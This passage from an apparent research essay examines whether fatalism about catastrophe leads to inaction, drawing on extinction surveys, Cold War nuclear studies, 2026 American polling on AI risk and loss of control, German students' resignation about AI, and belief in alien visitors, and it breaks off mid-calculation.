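| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future (nihilism) | 32% | 38% |
| We are facing a final conflict between good and evil (fundamentalism) | 29% | 58% |
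| We need to return to traditional religious teachings (fundamentalism) | 31% | 47% |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life (activism) | 78% | 77% |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement (activism) | 69% | 65% |

People who thought extinction likely were more inclined than others to look after their own families, and twice as likely to hold the religious belief that good and evil are in a final conflict. But they were about as likely as everyone else to want the world to change its way of life.

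Among people who thought extinction at least 50% likely, 60% agreed with the nihilist answer, looking after themselves and those they love, and 77% agreed with the activist answer, transforming the world's way of life. Those shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of the group agreed with both. This can be reasonable, since a parent might want both a global treaty and a stock of food at home. Randle and Eckersley warn that only activism deals constructively with global threats, though they accept that the attitudes can overlap.

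The wording of the statements limits what we can conclude from the answers. The first statement includes the claim that the world's future looks grim, so anyone who expects extinction already agrees with half of it. The activist statements are about what "we" need or where hope lies, and people can agree with them without committing to do anything. Randle and Eckersley also doubt that people had carefully assessed the risks, and think the answers more likely reflect a general fear and loss of faith in progress.

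People who expected extinction showed little sign of being overwhelmed by it. The correlation between people's estimates of the risk and how stressed they had felt in the past month was only 0.15, so the estimates accounted for about 2% of the variation in stress. People with higher estimates also tended to be more concerned about global problems (a correlation of 0.26), so they hadn't stopped caring.

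Young people's answers about climate change are bleaker. In a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, published by Caroline Hickman and colleagues in 2021, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet remarks that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. Hickman's survey can't support that claim, because it focused on young people's distress and their views of their governments rather than on whether those who felt doomed did less. If anything, Billet's own results suggest the opposite, since people who expected a near and human-caused end supported more action.

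Adam Mayer and Keith Smith's 2019 study of climate fatalism in several countries offers better support for his remark. It found that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to pay to address it or to change their own behaviour. Calling a problem "unstoppable" implies that no remedy would work, whereas a person can call humanity "doomed" to demand action. Bird's surveys showed a similar difference between despair and the belief that nothing will change.

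### Nuclear war, preventable or survivable

During the Cold War, most Americans regarded nuclear war as a real possibility and did nothing about it. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies of their views. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at a third on average, and people in Chicago put it at a half. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. About 77% wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their arsenals together, but most people wrote no letters, signed no petitions and gave no money.

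Two small groups did act. Antinuclear activists wrote to politicians and donated to campaigns, while survivalists built shelters, stored food and planned how to evacuate their families. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared them in 1983 and found that the two groups held opposite beliefs about what could be done.

| Group, as Fiske describes it | Can citizens help prevent nuclear war? | Can people survive it? | Usual response |
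|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citizens | No | No | Nothing beyond supporting a freeze |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Political action |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Private preparation |

Survivalists are the most instructive group here because they were fatalistic about the war and still worked hard. A researcher who counted only political action would miss all of that work. Survivalists blamed the danger on historical forces, not governments or citizens, and didn't feel that they had much effect on their own lives. They were confident only that they could get through the war once it came, and they reported little worry about it. People who think humanity has lost control to machines might respond similarly if they can imagine a place or a way of life that the machines would leave alone.

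Other fatalists responded by helping people. A survey by Hamilton and colleagues, which Fiske also describes, identified "altruistic fatalists", who thought that nuclear war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it, so they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They reported little anxiety. "Hedonists" also thought war was likely, but took it as a reason to enjoy themselves while they could. So believing that nobody can control the danger seems to rule out trying to prevent the catastrophe, but leaves people to decide what to do instead.

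### Efficacy or fear

Fiske concluded that activists differed from other people mainly in that they thought about nuclear war more often and believed more strongly that citizens could help prevent it. Their emotions differed less consistently. Activists sometimes reported more worry and anger, and less hopelessness, but their feelings were only somewhat more extreme than other people's.

Fear may have been a poor predictor of who acted because it was so common. When interviewers asked about nuclear war, the typical person reported fear and terror. But most people didn't think about the subject often, whereas activists thought about it for several minutes a day. That pattern seems to have continued after the Cold War. Lytle and Karl surveyed more than 1,500 Americans for *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* and found that most don't think about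 nuclear risk at all.

Efficacy was not enough by itself, though. Wolf, Gregory and Stephan used Rogers's protection motivation theory to predict who intended to join antinuclear activities. People had stronger intentions if they felt politically capable and thought political action works, but also if they thought nuclear war would be both terrible and likely. Someone who is sure she could prevent a war has no reason to try if she thinks there won't be one. Hamilton and colleagues' "romanticists", who trusted human goodness to prevent war, felt little anxiety and gave the issue little thought.

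Fear can also affect people in different ways. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, tested frightening messages, messages meant to raise efficacy, and plain information. The frightening messages made women more active against nuclear weapons and men less active. A survey that averaged men and women might have found no effect of fear. According to *The possibility of nuclear war*, people who were more distressed about the threat also tried harder to escape or avoid it mentally, which is closer to Witte's fear control than to activism.

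Worrying about annihilation is also different from expecting it. According to Powell's master's thesis, Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman distinguished the two in survey answers from American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984. They called frequent worry about nuclear war "nuclear concern" and the belief that annihilation was humanity's likely fate "nuclear despair", and found that the two had different patterns of answers. A single question about fear could therefore group people who are alert to a danger with people who have lost hope for the future.

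On balance, activists differed from other people more in their sense of efficacy than in their fear, at least in America in the 1980s. The evidence is not especially strong. Much of it comes from college students and local samples, and Fiske had to rely on many unpublished papers because researchers were still producing the data.

### *The Day After*

In November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath. More than 80 million Americans watched it, according to *Before and after the day after* (Smith, Adams and colleagues, 1986). Researchers had prepared surveys in advance, so they had a rare chance to see how beliefs and intentions change together.

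Fiske found a dozen studies in which the film had no effect on views about nuclear policy. The White House, Congress and the networks did not get large numbers of letters or calls, though some people contacted antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. The film's clearest effect was that Americans thought more about nuclear war for a few weeks, whether or not they had seen it.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, interviewed people at home two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, had less desire to survive one, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one. Schofield and Pavelchak describe these reactions as depressive. But people were also more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they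 had watched the film.

If people's intentions to act depended only on efficacy, those intentions should have fallen. Thinking more about the danger may have raised them by more than the loss of efficacy lowered them. The loss may also have been slight, since Fiske's earlier review reported essentially no effect on efficacy. Either way, people still wanted to act despite a modest drop in their sense of control, though the survey doesn't show how many of them acted.

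It also doesn't show that the film caused the changes. Many of them also appeared in people who hadn't watched it, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity. Other news could have contributed, since the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also mislead, because the Connecticut dissertation found that people with a greater sense of control over political events were more likely to watch. Viewers might therefore still have been more confident than non-viewers even if the film weakened everybody's confidence.

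### Fatalism as a cause or an excuse

Surveys can show that fatalists do less, but not that fatalism is the cause. People who are inactive for some other reason, such as being busy or finding meetings dull, may become fatalists because it is more comfortable to think that nothing would have worked than that they could have helped and didn't. Psychologists have long known that people who notice a conflict between their beliefs and their behaviour often change the beliefs.

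Suppose a survey of 1,000 people who fear a catastrophe produces these results, which are invented.

| | Active | Inactive | Share who are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalists | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 240 | 560 | 30% |

One explanation is that fatalism stops people from acting. If so, 60 of the 200 fatalists (30%) would have been active without it, but it discouraged 40 of those 60. A campaign that convinced all the fatalists that action works would then gain 40 activists.

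The other explanation begins with 260 active people and 740 inactive ones, none of them fatalists. Over time, 180 of the inactive people decide that nothing can be done, because this makes them feel better about staying at home, and 20 of the active ones lose hope but carry on. This produces exactly the same table. In this case, a campaign that persuaded every fatalist that something can be done would recruit nobody, because fatalism was never what kept the inactive ones at home, and they could probably find another excuse.

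Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, favour the first explanation. They attribute inaction to people's sense that one person can't make a difference, and conclude that teaching people about the danger won't achieve much unless it also gives them a sense of efficacy. This is plausible and consistent with most of the theories of motivation. But Fuld and Nevin reason from decision theory, and people who have a good reason not to act may be inactive for a different reason.

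Fiske points out that most people rarely take part in politics beyond voting, whatever the issue. If so, inaction on nuclear war needs no special explanation, and a sense of powerlessness may be only something people report when an interviewer brings up the subject. Someone who never thinks about nuclear war also has no guilt about inaction to excuse, so fatalism is most likely to be an excuse among people who often think about the danger and feel they should be doing something.

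Action can also change beliefs. Activists may come to believe in their influence because they have seen a meeting fill up or a politician change position. Those who never see results may leave, as probably happened on the Extinction Rebellion mailing list, so a survey of the remaining activists would undercount those who had lost hope. Either process would make efficacy and activism correlate even if efficacy had never prompted anyone to join.

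A third factor could produce both the belief and the behaviour. Antinuclear activists tended to feel in control of their lives, to have taken part in other kinds of politics, and to have friends and relatives who supported their activism. Someone with politically active friends is likely both to hear that campaigns succeed and to be invited to join them. Similarly, Fiske notes that people with more anxiety about nuclear war reported lower self-esteem and less social support, but it was unclear whether the anxiety had made them vulnerable or vulnerable people were quicker to worry about nuclear war. Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and other variables, which rules out some explanations of this kind but not those involving variables they didn't measure.

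Researchers could question the same people every few months to see whether active people become fatalists before they drop out, which would suggest that fatalism causes inaction, or afterwards, which would suggest that it is an excuse. Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed people twice, but both surveys took place around a single event, so the study was too short to show which came first.

An experiment could test more directly whether people use fatalism as an excuse not to help. Researchers could ask people who fear a catastrophe for either two minutes of help or two evenings a week, chosen at random, and then ask everyone whether anything can still be done. Both groups face the same danger, so if people become more fatalistic after the larger request, they are probably looking for a way to refuse it. A larger request might also make the problem sound harder to solve, so the researchers would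 have to tell both groups that the campaign needs some people for each task.

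## What people who fear losing control to AI say and do

Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI threatening human survival, but hardly any have joined a protest about it. They may feel powerless, but they may also doubt the danger, think it is far off or have more pressing worries. Pollsters rarely ask whether people think anyone can still prevent the outcome they fear, though that question would best separate these explanations.

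### Losing control of AI and being destroyed by it

A few polls have asked about control as well as extinction. The table draws on Android Central, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll of American adults | What it asked about | Answers |
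|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | AI becoming "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore" | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First for POLITICO, 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
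| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

The YouGov survey is the most useful of these because it had separate questions about losing control of AI and being destroyed by it. At least 10% of respondents thought humans would probably lose control of AI but did not think AI would probably destroy humanity. In total, 63% expected humans to lose control, and 60% thought AI was likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. These figures add up to 123%, so at least 23% expected both. These people may be picturing something like the benevolent machine rule that Teslo's acquaintance hoped for.

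However, the survey didn't ask whether anyone could stop humans from losing control, so Ruth and Omar might both answer "very likely".

Questions about concern are even harder to interpret. A commenter in the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that "how concerned are you" could be asking how worried people are given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might be very concerned because everyone would die. A fatalist who has accepted extinction might say he isn't concerned at all, and a pollster would then count him with people who think AI is safe.

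Americans also tend to worry more about people using AI to harm humanity (52% in a Quinnipiac University poll) than about autonomous AI agents (33%). This matters for motivation because voters and courts can put pressure on people. Much of the fear in these polls may therefore leave more room for action than a belief that no one can control the machines.

Most people want humans to keep control even where a machine would do better. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how people would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on AI alone, 81% wanted both AI and a human, and 14% wanted only a human. This conflicts with the reasoning Mills attributed to some Anthropic employees, that it begins to look irrational to refuse to let a better decision-maker decide.

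### Expecting one thing and asking for another

Most Americans seem to expect humans to lose control to AI but still ask the government to keep control, which fatalists would have little reason to do. The YouGov and AP-NORC polls questioned different people almost a year apart, so we can't combine their percentages to find how many people hold both views. But in a single survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, most respondents thought that someone would develop superhuman AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in development until it proves safe. These groups must overlap, so at least some people support a pause that they don't expect to succeed, or expect only to delay superhuman AI.

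Support for a pause in a survey is weak evidence against fatalism, because it commits respondents to nothing. It also shows that a general belief in inevitability may have little effect on policy support, just as people can think crime is inevitable and still want a police force.

People are much less confident that anyone will apply the remedies they support. Quinnipiac University found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, but 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. An American might therefore think that regulation would work and still see no point in writing to Congress. A single survey question about whether "something can be done" can't distinguish doubt that a remedy would work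 from doubt that anyone will apply it.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated that the president would let companies do whatever they want. She was complaining about people who could act and had chosen not to, which is different from thinking that no one could act.

Some people also feel that they have little control over AI in their own lives. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, describes a British survey by King's College London in which 70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. One respondent said that people can stop using AI but can't escape it. Devlin thinks this powerlessness is adding to resentment of the big technology companies, and points to lawsuits over copyright, marches against data centres and tens of thousands of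 letters to members of parliament about private data. Her examples don't show that the people who feel powerless are the ones protesting.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 several people in the AI industry warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, which provided a rough natural test of how such news affects the public. The blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes these warnings. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

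On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should pace the growth of AI's abilities. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and soon afterwards called such fears a hoax.

SmarterArticles argues that the public came to believe the warnings and that then "nothing happened". To support the first claim, it compares answers to two different questions. In October 2025, 53% thought AI would probably destroy humanity, and in September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of extinction could reasonably call it both unlikely and a moderate risk, so she would count towards the second figure but not the first, even if she never changed her mind.

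Polls that repeated the same question suggest a less dramatic change. Quinnipiac University asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), and 53% in September, after the warnings. Concern about survival could still have risen, since people can expect AI to be useful at work next year and to kill them later. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes such a rise in a poll taken on 18–21 September.

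Much of the longer-term increase has been on the political left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. One explanation is that people follow the politicians they trust, so hearing Trump dismiss the danger gives conservatives less reason to worry and may give liberals more. If so, some people's answers may reflect their political loyalty as much as how dangerous they think AI is.

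News reports in September also presented loss of control as something that could still be prevented. Amodei's essay proposed a remedy, and rival companies agreed with its direction. On 3 September, before Coxon resigned, the legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause frontier development. The warnings therefore combined fear with at least some response efficacy, which should have made people more likely to act, according to research on fear appeals. But Americans might also have concluded that senators and chief executives were dealing with the problem, just as people who read good news about carbon emissions seem to have concluded that emissions were being dealt with.

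### Did nothing happen?

The evidence that people did nothing is weaker than it looks. SmarterArticles relies heavily on a march through King's Cross in London, where about 300 people walked past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised it, and PauseAI called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. But it took place on 28 February 2026, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people responded to the September warnings, only how few protested beforehand. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said that each of its protests had been bigger than the last, which could be true even if all of them were small.

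There was no obvious surge in the weeks after the warnings either. A photograph with Ortutay and Sanders' article is captioned as showing a small group supporting AI restrictions outside New York's City Hall on 5 October, before a council hearing on AI safety. But a weekday council hearing would rarely draw a crowd, and one photograph is weak evidence about a whole country. Membership and donation figures from before and after September would be much better, but campaign groups don't seem to have published comparable ones. Petition totals would help too, although signing takes so little effort that they would mostly measure how many people saw the link.

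SmarterArticles also notes that AI was not among the 16 national worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey. Health care ranked first, with 61% of Americans worried about it a great deal. If Gallup didn't offer AI as an option, the survey doesn't show whether people were worried about it, though the omission suggests that Gallup didn't think AI important enough to include.

The essay appeared on 12 October, three weeks before the midterm elections, in which voters acted against at least one part of the AI industry. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states (reported in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

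These voters were probably acting on local concerns rather than trying to save humanity. Capital B reports that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution. Opinion had turned against data centres well before September. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed having one in their community. Texas Scorecard (2026) gives electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) as the leading reasons, and The Star also mentions noise. Some people may have voted against a data centre because they feared superintelligence, but we can't tell from the results how many did.

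The ballots make it harder to argue that Americans feel powerless against AI companies in general. A resident who votes against a data centre has a clear choice, can see the result within days and may stop the construction. She can't be sure her vote will have a comparable effect on superintelligence, since the company could build elsewhere. Voting also takes almost no extra effort once she is at the polling station to choose a senator, while someone who marches through King's Cross gives up an afternoon. The difference in turnout may therefore partly reflect effort rather than which dangers people think they can control.

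AI had a smaller effect on the elections themselves. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that it didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. But campaign groups that wanted stricter AI safety rules did well, and those backed by the industry did badly. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. American politics had therefore changed by November, but there had been little or no mass protest over extinction, and the elections don't show that the September warnings caused the political change.

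### Why fear so seldom becomes action

Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely treat it as a leading political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Of all respondents, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

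| Share of all voters in Jain's poll | AI is a top-two issue | AI is not a top-two issue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not say that it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two political priorities (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because these figures are rounded, the true difference could be slightly larger or almost zero. So expecting AI to end humanity had hardly any relationship with making it a political priority, at least before September.

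The title of Jain's piece is unfair to these voters. Someone can care a great deal about extinction and still put rent and health care first, especially if she can choose only two issues. But low salience, the pollsters' term for when people give an issue little attention or weight, explains a lot of inaction. It probably also explained a lot of the inaction on nuclear war in the 1980s.

Low salience can't be the whole explanation, because it needs explaining too. When asked for their top issues, voters probably think of things politicians can affect. Voters who think no government could stop AI have little reason to name it, so the poll results will make their fatalism look like lack of interest. Jain's figures are as consistent with fatalism as with inattention.

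The perceived distance of the threat probably contributes. The POLITICO poll asked about AI destroying humanity "someday", which could mean in five years or five hundred. In 2023 YouGov found that 51% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, and few people would give up their free time to work on a problem on that timescale. People also tend to expect AI to harm others more than themselves. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* reports that only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it could make their own job obsolete.

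Others doubt the warnings. Anadolu Agency reports that about half of the people in the POLITICO poll thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI seem more powerful. This scepticism is understandable, since the same leaders still sell the product. Someone who thinks the warnings are advertising has no reason to act on them, however much influence she believes she has. But disbelief can't easily explain the 37% who called the risk significant or almost certain, unless many of them didn't mean it.

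Using a chatbot is poor evidence that someone's fear of AI is insincere, because one person who gives up chatbots makes practically no difference to whether anyone builds superintelligence. SmarterArticles suggests that people don't hold the belief that AI could cause extinction the way they hold other convictions, since they read about extinction and then ask a chatbot to draft an email. But in YouGov's 2023 survey, people who often used AI tools were more worried about AI ending humanity than people who never used them (63% against 37%).

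Powerlessness is the most important explanation here but has the least direct evidence. Distrust of both parties and of company leaders fits it, but the high support for regulation fits it less well. Public First could test it with the answers it already has, by checking whether the 17% who think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity are more or less likely to want a pause than those who call the risk significant. If the most certain group wanted a pause less, that would suggest that some had given up. To rule out other reasons, Public First would still need to ask people whether they think a pause would work.

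Fiske's point that most people rarely do anything political beyond voting also applies to AI. So does Olson's argument about free riding, which holds whether or not a person is frightened.

### German students and a future already decided

Interviews and workshops can show how powerlessness feels, which polls mostly miss. In *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026) describe what they call "AI resignation" among German students. In 2024 and 2025 they ran workshops for 15- to 18-year-olds on subjects such as social media, data protection and the stories people tell about AI. The students repeatedly said they felt they had little influence and little hope for the future. They linked this to their dependence on digital services, the power of AI companies and the common claim that AI is inevitable.

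The researchers trace the resignation to four conflicts in the students' lives. The first is that students enjoy social media and chatbots but feel trapped by them, because anyone who stops using them risks losing touch with friends. One boy had noticed that he no longer got bored because he always reached for TikTok, and asked what else he was supposed to do. The second is that ChatGPT makes homework easier, but students worry that they are learning less. One said that "we're all just getting dumber".

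In the third conflict, students repeatedly try and fail to limit their screen time, setting locks on their apps and then switching them off. They usually blame their own lack of self-control, though the researchers blame companies that design apps to hold people's attention. This is personal helplessness in Abramson and colleagues' sense, so it should damage self-esteem as well as motivation. The students are also more like Hiroto's participants with the dead button than most people who fear AI are, because they have repeatedly tried and failed to take control rather than just read that control is impossible.

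The fourth conflict is about careers. An eleventh-grade student had always wanted to be an architect but was no longer sure, because AI would probably be able to do the work soon. Some students also worried that their online posts would follow them into adulthood. Siebold and colleagues say that such students adapt to a future that seems already decided, for instance by curating their online image.

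Siebold and colleagues go further and claim that resignation helps produce the future people are resigned to. If people use systems they distrust and stop imagining alternatives, companies can more easily say there is no alternative, and regulators face less pressure to find one. Amodei similarly remarked that belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling, but Siebold and colleagues direct their argument at the AI industry. The mechanism is plausible. Companies would benefit from resignation, but that doesn't show that it keeps them powerful, since they might be just as powerful if their users were angry. The researchers do not compare places or periods with more and less resignation.

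The study is good evidence that some teenagers feel this way, but poor evidence of how many do. The article is mainly social theory and doesn't report how many students took part or how many expressed resignation. A workshop about data collection and powerful companies may also encourage students to talk about feeling powerless. Siebold and colleagues cite surveys in which young Germans are more politically engaged than earlier generations but see few ways to shape the future. They did not measure whether the resigned students did less. They propose giving students a place to discuss these feelings together and a real say in technology, which is sensible but untested.

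### Losing a career and losing a future

None of the quoted students was talking about human extinction. The future architect expected to be looking for another profession. His despair is about AI and partly about control, but it gives us little reason to predict that he would refuse to campaign against a threat to human survival.

Many adults who say that AI frightens them are also thinking mainly of work. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports growing concern about jobs among young Americans. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human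 control. Some of them may not have distinguished the two, since a truck driver could see a self-driving truck as both a threat to his job and AI out of human control.

Someone who despairs about a career usually has more options left than someone who despairs about survival. Theusch could retrain, join a union or vote for a politician who promises to keep human drivers. He might fail at all of these and still help his grandchildren through college. If he thought that AI would kill everyone within ten years, only preventing the catastrophe would help. That belief could focus his efforts on prevention, or leave him with nothing to do if he thought prevention impossible.

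A wealthy investor, by contrast, may have no worries about work but despair because he sees a high chance of human extinction. Researchers who ask only whether people feel "hopeless about AI" would give him and the architecture student the same score, though the student might want career advice and the investor might fund a campaign. Because the two kinds of despair may lead to different actions, Granulo and colleagues' finding that talk of lost jobs makes people less politically engaged may not apply to talk of lost control.

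### Therapists' clients

Therapists have begun to hear about both fears. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collects accounts from newspapers. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that she now regularly discussed fears about AI with clients, including those outside the technology industry. She said she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Mark Wilkes, another therapist, called the feeling "techistential dread" and described it as the vertigo of not knowing whether a new advance will help people or threaten them.

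Wilkes describes uncertainty, which is almost the opposite of fatalism. Someone who lies awake wondering whether the next model will be dangerous still thinks that things could go either way, and might be easier to recruit to a campaign than a client who is sure that humanity has lost control, though that client may also be miserable.

Accounts like these show that some people are distressed enough to seek help or to bring up AI in therapy. They don't show how common this distress is, because people in therapy are more anxious than average and Thompson's clients live where many AI companies are based. Coleman expects the number of such cases to rise exponentially but gives no figures. The therapists also say little about what their clients do. An anxious client may be avoiding the news, or may have come to therapy because she is worn out from campaigning every weekend, like the despairing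 activists in Bird's surveys who reported burnout.

### Researchers who stop saving for retirement

People who work on AI have more reason than most to take extinction seriously, and some have changed their plans because of it. Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened", that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans, and that some had looked at rural property. Fiske's survivalists responded to the threat of nuclear war in much the same way. A house in the country probably wouldn't help against a superintelligent machine, so the plans may be for something milder, such as riots or economic collapse.

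Other researchers have stopped planning for the distant future but kept working on prevention. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (The Atlantic), Wong (2025) reported that Nate Soares of MIRI did not put money into a retirement account because he did not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason, though he also expected everything to be automated by then. Soares was still making the case for prevention at Harvard in March 2026.

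This combination makes sense. Suppose a researcher thinks there is only a 20% chance that people will be alive and using money when she reaches retirement. Each $100 she saves is worth about a fifth of what it would be to someone certain of a normal old age. The same belief gives her more reason to spend this year on preventing a catastrophe, provided she thinks the work could help. Growiec and Prettner argue that people who expect extinction will care less about the future, which may be true of her retirement saving but not of her work.

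Hubinger's position is similar. A more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade can still leave a large chance that it won't, and Hubinger leads a team whose work is meant to improve the odds. Researchers like these also have a salary, a professional identity and colleagues who share their fears, any of which could keep them working after their hopes had faded. A truck driver with the same fears has none of these supports for work on AI safety.

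The cases are mixed. Yudkowsky, by his own account, was trying a little less hard, and the researcher landfish mentioned had lost motivation too. People who gave up completely are the least likely to appear in such accounts, because journalists interview those who are still working on the problem or who resigned publicly, not those who left quietly for unrelated work.

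## Belief that a non-human intelligence is already in charge

People who think extraterrestrials already direct human affairs believe that humanity lost control of its future long ago or never had it, whereas most people who fear superintelligent machines think humanity still has some control left to lose. No one has shown that such visitors exist, but many people believe in them.

### How many people believe in visitors

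On 8 May 2026 the American government began publishing its files on UFOs, which officials now call unidentified anomalous phenomena, or UAP. By early August it had released more than 450 reports in four batches, according to *America Is Finally Taking Extraterrestrials Seriously* (Kluger, 2026). In one report, two boys in Minnesota in 1948 saw a grey disc about two feet wide land in their yard, whistle like a teakettle and fly away.

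CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,023 American adults in early June, and 51% thought UFO reports "might sometimes" result from alien spacecraft visiting Earth. When Gallup (2026) surveyed 1,200 adults in July, only 37% thought some UFOs *had been* alien spacecraft. Another 49% thought human activity or nature could explain every sighting, and 13% had no opinion.

The polls probably differ because of how they were worded and reported, not because belief collapsed in a month. "Might sometimes" is easier to agree with than "have been", and CBS's results put everyone on one side or the other. An earlier YouGov poll with CBS's wording found 32% on each side and 36% on neither, so the people who took a side split evenly, almost exactly as in CBS's poll. About half of Americans therefore lean towards believing in visitors if they have to choose, but only about a third do if they can stay undecided.

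The files seem to have changed few minds. Gallup's figure after the first releases was 37%, between the 33% it found in 2019 and the 41% it found in 2021. In the CBS poll, 29% said the files made them more likely to believe that alien life had visited Earth, 14% said less likely, and 57% said they made no difference. Only 13% had heard a lot about them. An earlier Pentagon report, which YouGov quotes, concluded that most sightings were misidentified ordinary objects and phenomena.

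### Visitors are not necessarily rulers

The pollsters did not ask whether the visitors control anything, and someone can believe that an alien spacecraft crashed in New Mexico in 1947 but still think that humans run the world. The polls can therefore give only an upper limit on how many people think aliens are in charge. In YouGov's November 2025 survey, 42% thought that aliens had definitely or probably visited in recent years. People who think that extraterrestrials run the world today should be in that group, but may be a tiny part of it.

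Far more people suspect their own government of withholding information. In Gallup's poll, 78% thought it knew more about UFOs than it was telling the public, up from 68% in 2019. People can lobby human officials or vote them out, and some do lobby them. Kluger describes the Disclosure Foundation, a nonprofit that presses for the release of UFO reports and supports whistle-blowers. In June it held a day-long forum in a Senate office building, with at least five members of Congress. So people interested in possible visitors can also be politically active, though these campaigners want information, not to prevent a catastrophe, and may not think that anyone but humans is in charge.

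### Influencing the visitors

The philosopher Magnus Vinding has considered what people should do if advanced aliens might already be near Earth. In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (2023), he starts with a 1% chance that they are, before looking at any UFO reports. If they are here, he thinks there is a 10% chance that they would leave no trace and a 30% chance that people would see them only occasionally. If they are not here, he thinks there is a 98% chance that people would see nothing truly unusual and about a 1.5% chance that they occasionally would. He then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the chance that aliens are here, given what people have seen.

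If people have seen nothing truly unusual:

(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.1%

If people have occasionally seen something truly unusual:
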